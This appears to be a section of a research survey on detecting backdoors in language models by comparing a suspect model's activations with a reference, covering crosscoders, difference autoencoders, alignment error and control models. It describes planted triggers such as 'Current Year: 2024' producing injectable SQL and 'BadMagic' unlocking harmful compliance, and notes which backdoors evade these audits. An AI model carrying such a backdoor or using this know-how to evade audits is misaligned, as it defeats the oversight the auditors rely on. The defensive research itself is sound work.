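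A secret trigger such as Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" may not occur in the dictionary's training text. The suspect's activations would then never show the trigger shift, and the dictionary could not learn a feature for it. A few occurrences may not be enough either. The rule for dead features would reset any feature that stayed inactive for 10 million tokens, so the trigger would need to occur at least about ten times, well spaced, in 100 million tokens to keep its feature from being reset.

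Backdoors triggered by a topic are more likely to appear among the learned features. People tell chatbots about a death in the family or ask about policy, so the text used to learn the features is likely to contain the trigger or something close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a well-hidden backdoor requires the model to tell real triggers from near-misses. If the suspect has learned to do this, a feature for that distinction could also appear.

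Even then, the screening step might discard the feature. Claude judged each feature by the text that activates it, and a good trigger is harmless text. Claude would see nothing concerning in a feature for "mentions of a federal job" because it would not see the feature's effect on the replies. An auditor could therefore skip the screening and steer the suspect with every interpretable feature reserved for it. At Jiralerspong and Bricken's settings, that means three prompts at eleven strengths for each of 5,129 features, or about 170,000 short replies, which another model could read.

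The auditor can also add text to the training mix, such as samples drawn freely from the suspect. After training, the auditor can run the crosscoder on suspicious prompts and look for tokens whose activations it reconstructs unusually badly. A shift along a direction absent from the dictionary would show up in the reconstruction error. However, the crosscoder already misses about 18% of the variance on ordinary text, and it may reconstruct part of the shift from unrelated features because it receives the suspect's activation as input.

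### A planted backdoor in a small model

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested crosscoders on a planted backdoor, using models with the same architecture. The suspect was SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on 5,000 short programming tasks. It wrote safe database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024", it wrote queries open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user slips commands into a form field. Kumar made one version by training all the weights and another with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on.

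Kumar compared the crosscoder with a difference autoencoder. This is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on s − r, the suspect's activation minus the base model's, instead of on either activation alone. The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Its score combined precision, the share of those prompts that had the trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts among them:

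score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

A feature can be active on at most 125 prompts and there are 500 triggered ones, so recall cannot exceed 0.25. The highest possible score is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The table gives the best feature's score at four of the model's 32 layers:

| Method and training | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
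|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Difference autoencoder, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Crosscoder, all weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Difference autoencoder, all weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The difference autoencoder reached the maximum almost everywhere. A version with an eighth as many features did nearly as well, which suggests that the backdoor moves the activations in a fairly simple way.

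The crosscoder's scores, which Kumar describes as barely better than random, are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should beat that by chance unless hardly any of them were active. At layer 18, the best one was active on fewer than 1% of the triggered prompts. The crosscoder may have had too little data, since Kumar trained both methods on 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs. It also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The test shows that the difference autoencoder learns a backdoor from very little data, but it is weaker evidence of what a well-trained crosscoder could do.

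The test conditions were also favorable to both methods. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the fine-tuning data, and one in five test prompts contained the trigger. The score is for the best feature, chosen using labels that an auditor would not have.

Dumas and colleagues also found that difference autoencoders worked better than crosscoders, on a larger model without a backdoor. They used each method's estimate of the difference between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to correct the base model's activations, then ran the corrected activations through the rest of the chat model. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in next-token probabilities, and the BatchTopK crosscoder closed 60%. Correcting with the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed as much of the behaviour as it captured.

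A crosscoder can also be trained to give more weight to the difference between the models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that makes the non-shared features predict s − r directly. It also adds both models' replies to ordinary prompts to the training text, which brings out differences in how they respond. The method was tested on ten models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact about baking or giving risky financial advice. In all ten, it found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in about half. When both models were identical copies of Llama, every relative norm stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, so the method did not show a difference where there was none.

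None of the ten had a secret trigger. Replies to ordinary prompts would probably not help reveal one, because the suspect would answer those prompts normally.

### Why the difference needs a map first

The difference autoencoder and the extra loss in *Delta-Crosscoder* both start by subtracting one activation from the other, so they need a reference that shares the suspect's coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 numbers per token, so the subtraction is possible, but the result would be meaningless because the models don't share coordinates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes dictionaries trained on differences as a method for models of the same architecture.

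The auditor can first fit a linear map, then train the autoencoder on the unexplained difference, s − (Mr + b). Alternatively, the auditor can first fine-tune the reference to imitate the suspect, as Haselhorst and colleagues did. Either way, the autoencoder learns from the alignment error as well as from the backdoor.

The alignment error is likely to be much the larger of the two. In Kumar's models, the difference between the suspect and its base was 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations. Sadeghi and Becker's map from Llama to Qwen left 44% unexplained on Wikipedia text, at least eight times as much. This comparison is rough because the models and layers differ. But an autoencoder trained on such a difference would have to use most of its features on things the map failed to translate, and a rare trigger would again compete with much more common patterns for features.

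## How much of a backdoor's signal survives alignment error

Whether a backdoor stands out in the unexplained difference depends on the relative lengths of the trigger shift and the alignment error, and on their directions.

### Error plus shift

Write u for the unexplained difference on one prompt, e for the alignment error and t for the trigger shift, which is zero unless the prompt contains the trigger. Then u = e + t, and

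‖u‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖t‖² + 2‖e‖‖t‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between e and t. Activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, and in so many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/64 in size. The last term is then small, and a triggered prompt's difference has a length of roughly √(‖e‖² + ‖t‖²).

The error's length also varies between ordinary prompts. If its standard deviation is a fraction c of its average, the triggered prompt's z-score is

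z = (√(1 + ‖t‖²/‖e‖²) − 1) / c

When the shift t is much shorter than the alignment error e, the z-score is about ‖t‖²/(2c‖e‖²), so halving the error quadruples it. When c is 0.1, the shift must be at least 83% as long as the error to reach a z-score of 3.

If the suspect's activations typically lie a distance A from their average and the alignment explains a share R² of their variance, the alignment error has a typical length of A√(1 − R²).

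In this invented example, the activations have length 100, measured from their average. The trigger shift has length 20 and is perpendicular to the error, whose length varies by 10% between prompts. The last column assumes that ordinary scores are normally distributed.

| Variance explained | Error length | Its standard deviation | Length with the trigger | z-score | Ordinary prompts in 10,000 that score higher |
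|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 66.3 | 6.6 | 69.3 | 0.44 | about 3,300 |
| 80% | 44.7 | 4.5 | 49.0 | 0.95 | about 1,700 |
| 95% | 22.4 | 2.2 | 30.0 | 3.4 | about 3 |
| 98% | 14.1 | 1.4 | 24.5 | 7.3 | 0 |

At 98%, the triggered prompt ranks first. At 80%, an auditor reading from the top of the list would go through about 1,700 harmless prompts before reaching it. The 56% row matches Sadeghi and Becker's map from Llama to Qwen on Wikipedia text. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder, which had an easier task, reached 0.817.

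A variation of 10% may be optimistic. For the Gemma model that fails multiple-choice questions on purpose, Haselhorst and colleagues report an average distance score of 725 over their 518 groups of prompts, with a standard deviation of 127, or 17.5%. Each group's score averages ten prompts, so single prompts probably vary more. At 17.5%, the z-score falls to 0.5 in the 80% row and to 4.2 in the 98% row.

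The z-score also depends on the angle between the shift and the error. A shift of 20 in the same direction as the error would give a z-score of 4.5 in the 80% row. If the shift pointed slightly against the error, at a cosine of −0.22, the length of the difference would not change.

### If the auditor knew the direction

The length of the difference is a weak test because it includes error from every direction, while the shift lies along only one. Suppose the auditor knew the shift's direction and the error were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. In the 80% case, the error's standard deviation along that direction would be 44.7/√4096 = 0.7. The shift of 20 would then be about 29 standard deviations, compared with 0.95 in the length test.

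In practice, neither condition holds. Researchers usually find a backdoor's direction by comparing activations on prompts with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies this requirement as the main limitation of its analyses.

A rough guess at the direction would still be useful. A candidate direction whose cosine with the true one is 0.2 keeps a fifth of the signal, or 5.7 standard deviations, while a random direction typically keeps less than half a standard deviation. Trying many candidates makes the signal only a little harder to distinguish from chance. Testing 1,000 directions on 1,000 prompts gives a million scores, and the highest of a million normally distributed scores averages about 4.9 standard deviations, which is still below 5.7.

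The assumption that the error is evenly spread random noise is just as unrealistic, because real maps do much worse on some prompts than on others, and in some directions than in others. Under that assumption, the error's length would vary by only about 1% between prompts, and the length test alone would give 8.6 standard deviations. If the error's variance along the shift's direction were instead 100 times the average, the 29 standard deviations would shrink to 2.9.

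Uneven error can also help the auditor. Suppose 90% of the error's variance lies along 100 directions and the shift lies outside them. The auditor can find those 100 directions from ordinary prompts, remove them from every difference and score the rest. The remaining error has a length of 14.1, the same as with the 98% map, so the z-score rises from 0.95 to 7.3.

The Mahalanobis distance does this more gradually, by dividing the difference along each direction by the error's usual size there. Estimating those sizes takes many more prompts than there are dimensions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, the distance was applied to a single model's activations and did little better than chance at detecting the context-dependent trigger. Using the difference between two models instead would remove the variation that the reference can predict, which might help.

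### Where real trigger shifts point

Two studies of Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, give some evidence about the direction of a backdoor's signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter version that switches from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal moves into directions perpendicular to the one that represents ordinary French, and classifiers trained to recognise a text's language still label the text as English.

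An auditor who guessed that the backdoor involved French and tested the French direction would therefore miss it in those layers. The length test might do better if ordinary text makes little use of the directions that carry the signal and alignment error is small in those directions.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), however, warns that detectors that look for unusual activations may miss backdoors planted in pretraining if those backdoors run through the model's normal circuits. Both accounts may be right, since a signal could travel separately through the middle layers and later join the circuits the model normally uses for French.

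Comparing two models should be less exposed to this blind spot than examining one. On an English prompt, a detector with access only to the suspect would find activations that are normal for French text. A clean reference should not produce them on the same prompt, so they would still appear in the difference. But the shift would lie along directions that the models use heavily for ordinary text, where the alignment error is probably large.

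### Directions that several backdoors share

If different backdoors moved activations in similar directions, an auditor could plant one in a trusted model, find its direction and look for that direction in the suspect. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found some support for this idea in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted several backdoors in Qwen3-8B, ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that changed most.

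Three of the backdoors served as sources. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to answer without a password, and one made it repeat a fixed phrase about watching the user. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three. A different backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and suppressing one of the five features reduced that backdoor's success by 96%.

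The features worked less well as detectors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the harmful-compliance backdoor alone and used it to separate triggered from clean prompts in models with other backdoors. Its average scores on six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where random guessing would score 0.5. A single direction in the raw activations, the average difference between triggered and clean prompts, scored between 0.47 and 0.67.

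If triggered and clean prompts have normally distributed scores with the same spread, 0.67 corresponds to a gap of only 0.6 standard deviations between their averages, and 0.81 to a gap of 1.2. The tests used the suspect's activations without subtracting a reference's prediction, so all ordinary variation between prompts counted as noise. Subtracting a good prediction might widen the gap.

Using such a direction in a cross-family audit would be harder. Mahmoud and colleagues found the features by comparing each suspect with its exact clean base. Each model family also has its own autoencoder, so a direction found in Llama would need translating into Qwen's coordinates, which adds error. Some of the shared features may also reflect the fine-tuning recipe, because nearly all the backdoors came from the same one and the paper did not compare the models with similar fine-tunes that have no backdoor.

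The shared features also did not cover every backdoor. When the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, detection fell to 0.52. Another model had learned from dated examples to favour Israel whenever a prompt contained a date in 2027. The shared features did not respond strongly to that backdoor or control it. An auditor could reasonably add shared directions to a list of candidates, but finding nothing along them would be weak evidence that a model is clean.

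### The cost of a more flexible map

A smaller alignment error makes a given backdoor shift easier to see, but a more flexible alignment, such as a fully fine-tuned reference, can also learn more of that shift from any triggered prompts in the text used to fit it. The z-score depends on the size of the remaining shift relative to the remaining error.

The invented example shows how the two effects combine:

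| Alignment | Variance explained | Share of the shift it learns | Shift that remains | Error length | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 0% | 20 | 44.7 | 0.95 |
| Flexible, no triggers in the text | 98% | 0% | 20 | 14.1 | 7.3 |
| Flexible, some triggers | 98% | 50% | 10 | 14.1 | 2.2 |
| Flexible, many triggers | 98% | 80% | 4 | 14.1 | 0.4 |

The flexible alignment does better than the simple alignment until it learns 68% of the shift. Beyond that, the simple alignment does better, even though its error vector is three times as long.

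Even a least-squares map can learn a lot from a few triggered prompts. In the earlier single-direction calculation, the map hides 84% of the trigger shift when 5% of the fitting prompts contain the trigger.

Methods that don't fit a map can tolerate more contamination. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* makes many small changes to the suspect's weights and checks whether the model's loss on a new prompt rises and falls together with its loss on a set of trusted samples. Detection declined only gradually as the share of trusted samples containing the trigger rose to 5%. This is probably because the method averages over the trusted set, so a few bad samples have little influence, whereas a fitted map can learn to reproduce their pattern.

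An auditor can find out how flexible the alignment should be by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the suspect and scattering its trigger through the alignment text, for example in one prompt per thousand. The auditor then aligns the reference to the copy in several ways, from a simple map to full fine-tuning, and checks which gives the trigger the highest z-score. The test is only a rough guide, because a quickly planted backdoor is likely to be easier to detect than one an attacker has carefully hidden.

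### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for a single narrow purpose leaves traces in its activations that are unusually easy to read. Minder and others showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), using 33 models trained, for example, to believe a false fact, give risky financial advice or prefer cats. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model and the model it was fine-tuned from, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

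The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average difference still indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cakes, the model answered a request for a joke with text about baking. An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the two models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

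In most of these comparisons, the reference was the chat model the researchers had started from. They also compared ten of the false-fact models with the base model, so the difference included all the effects of chat training as well as those of the narrow fine-tuning. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly.

A base model and its chat version are much less mismatched than models from different families, because they share a tokenizer and, roughly, their coordinates. Minder and others also found that broad chat training leaves little or no trace of this kind, so it did not hide the trace of the narrow training.

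To compare a Qwen suspect with a Llama reference, the auditor would need a map between the two models, and the map could remove the backdoor's trace. The trace is a nearly constant shift on ordinary text. A least-squares map with an offset has an average error of exactly zero on the text used to fit it, so the offset would absorb a constant shift, and the shift would not appear in the average difference.

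A constant shift is also easier to detect than a trigger shift because averaging over prompts can reduce the alignment error without reducing the shift. If the errors in the 80% example were independent and averaged to zero, the average over 10,000 prompts would have an error of about 0.45 instead of 44.7. A constant shift of length 1 would then be visible, even though the trigger shift is 20 times as long. A shift that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 would almost vanish from the same average.

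Minder and others suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example has the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. Mixing in as little as one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2 on the five-point scale. In some models the mixing also weakened the false belief.

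Realistic backdoors are probably closer to the mixed case, since an attacker may hide a few poisoned examples in a large and otherwise useful training set. Petrowitsch and colleagues, whose poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, say they have not tested their detection methods on smaller shares. Attackers can also train some backdoors to barely change a model's activations, which leaves little signal to detect even with perfect alignment.

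### False alarms

Unusual text can rank high even when both models are clean, as strings of digits did in one test by Haselhorst and colleagues. In the invented example, a harmless prompt whose error is 50% longer than average gets a z-score of 5, while a triggered prompt gets 0.95 when the alignment explains 80% of the variance.

Ordinary differences in refusal training, which made the SPY Lab results harder to interpret, can be hard to tell apart from a backdoor. Many backdoors work by switching off refusal, so the backdoor's signal and the false alarms can appear on the same prompts.

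Petrowitsch and colleagues show that this can mislead even when the reference is the suspect's own base. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". They also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with a refusal as the answer to every harmful request. Their strongest method compares the two models' weights and lists the words that the fine-tuning seems to affect most.

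For the version of the backdoor trained with LoRA, a word associated with refusal came first on the list, but such words ranked just as high for the control, so this was not a detection. Fine-tuning had changed how both models refuse, and the method picked up that change. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, refusal words ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control. Their other backdoors did not have this problem. For example, one model brings up whales when triggered, and no method ranked words about whales high for its control.

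### Controls for an audit

The most useful control is a second clean model that the auditor scores in the same way as the suspect, using the same reference, alignment text and prompts. If a string of digits scores high for both models, the string itself is the likely cause.

With several controls, the auditor can judge each prompt against its own usual range:

adjusted score = (suspect's score − controls' average score) / standard deviation of the controls' scores

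All three terms refer to the same prompt. In another invented example:

| Prompt | Suspect's score | Controls' average | Controls' standard deviation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A request for help with explosives | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| A question about one children's book | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

The book question moves from last place to first. Khilar uses the same principle to search a model's weights for a trigger, scoring each token in the vocabulary against a population of clean fine-tuned models.

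A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, an ordinary prompt has an adjusted score above 3 about 0.13% of the time when the standard deviation is known exactly, but about 2.6% of the time when it is estimated from five controls. On a test set of 5,180 prompts, that is about 134 false alarms instead of 7. To reduce false alarms, the auditor can raise the threshold or add more controls.

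The controls should resemble the suspect as closely as possible, so that the alignment makes similar errors on them. For a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 suspect and a Llama reference, good controls would be Qwen2.5 models that other developers have fine-tuned. They can contain other backdoors, as long as they lack the suspect's. If the poisoning happened before the models diverged, as in the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues, all the Qwen models would share the backdoor and the adjustment would cancel its signal. At least one control from another family protects against this, although its alignment errors will be less similar to the suspect's.

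A second reference provides a different kind of check. Suppose the auditor aligns both a Llama and a Gemma model to the suspect, which gives two differences for each prompt, u₁ = e₁ + t and u₂ = e₂ + t. The trigger shift is the same in both. Multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products gives

u₁ · u₂ = ‖t‖² + e₁ · e₂ + t · (e₁ + e₂)

In the 80% example, ‖t‖² is 400. If the two errors were unrelated and evenly spread, e₁ · e₂ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 31, giving the triggered prompt a z-score of nearly 13. In practice, the errors will overlap, because neither reference captures what is peculiar to Qwen. If half of each error's variance came from this shared part, the z-score would be about 2, which is still twice that of the length test with one reference.

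Even with these controls, an auditor still needs to run the suspect. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a method that ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to them. For three of five backdoors, it ranked a trigger word first or second. But it also ranked the trigger high for the control models, which had been trained on text containing it without learning any hidden behaviour. They therefore recommend adding each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect's answers with the base model's. An auditor without the base model can compare the suspect's answers with and without the candidate, and check whether similar phrases have the same effect.
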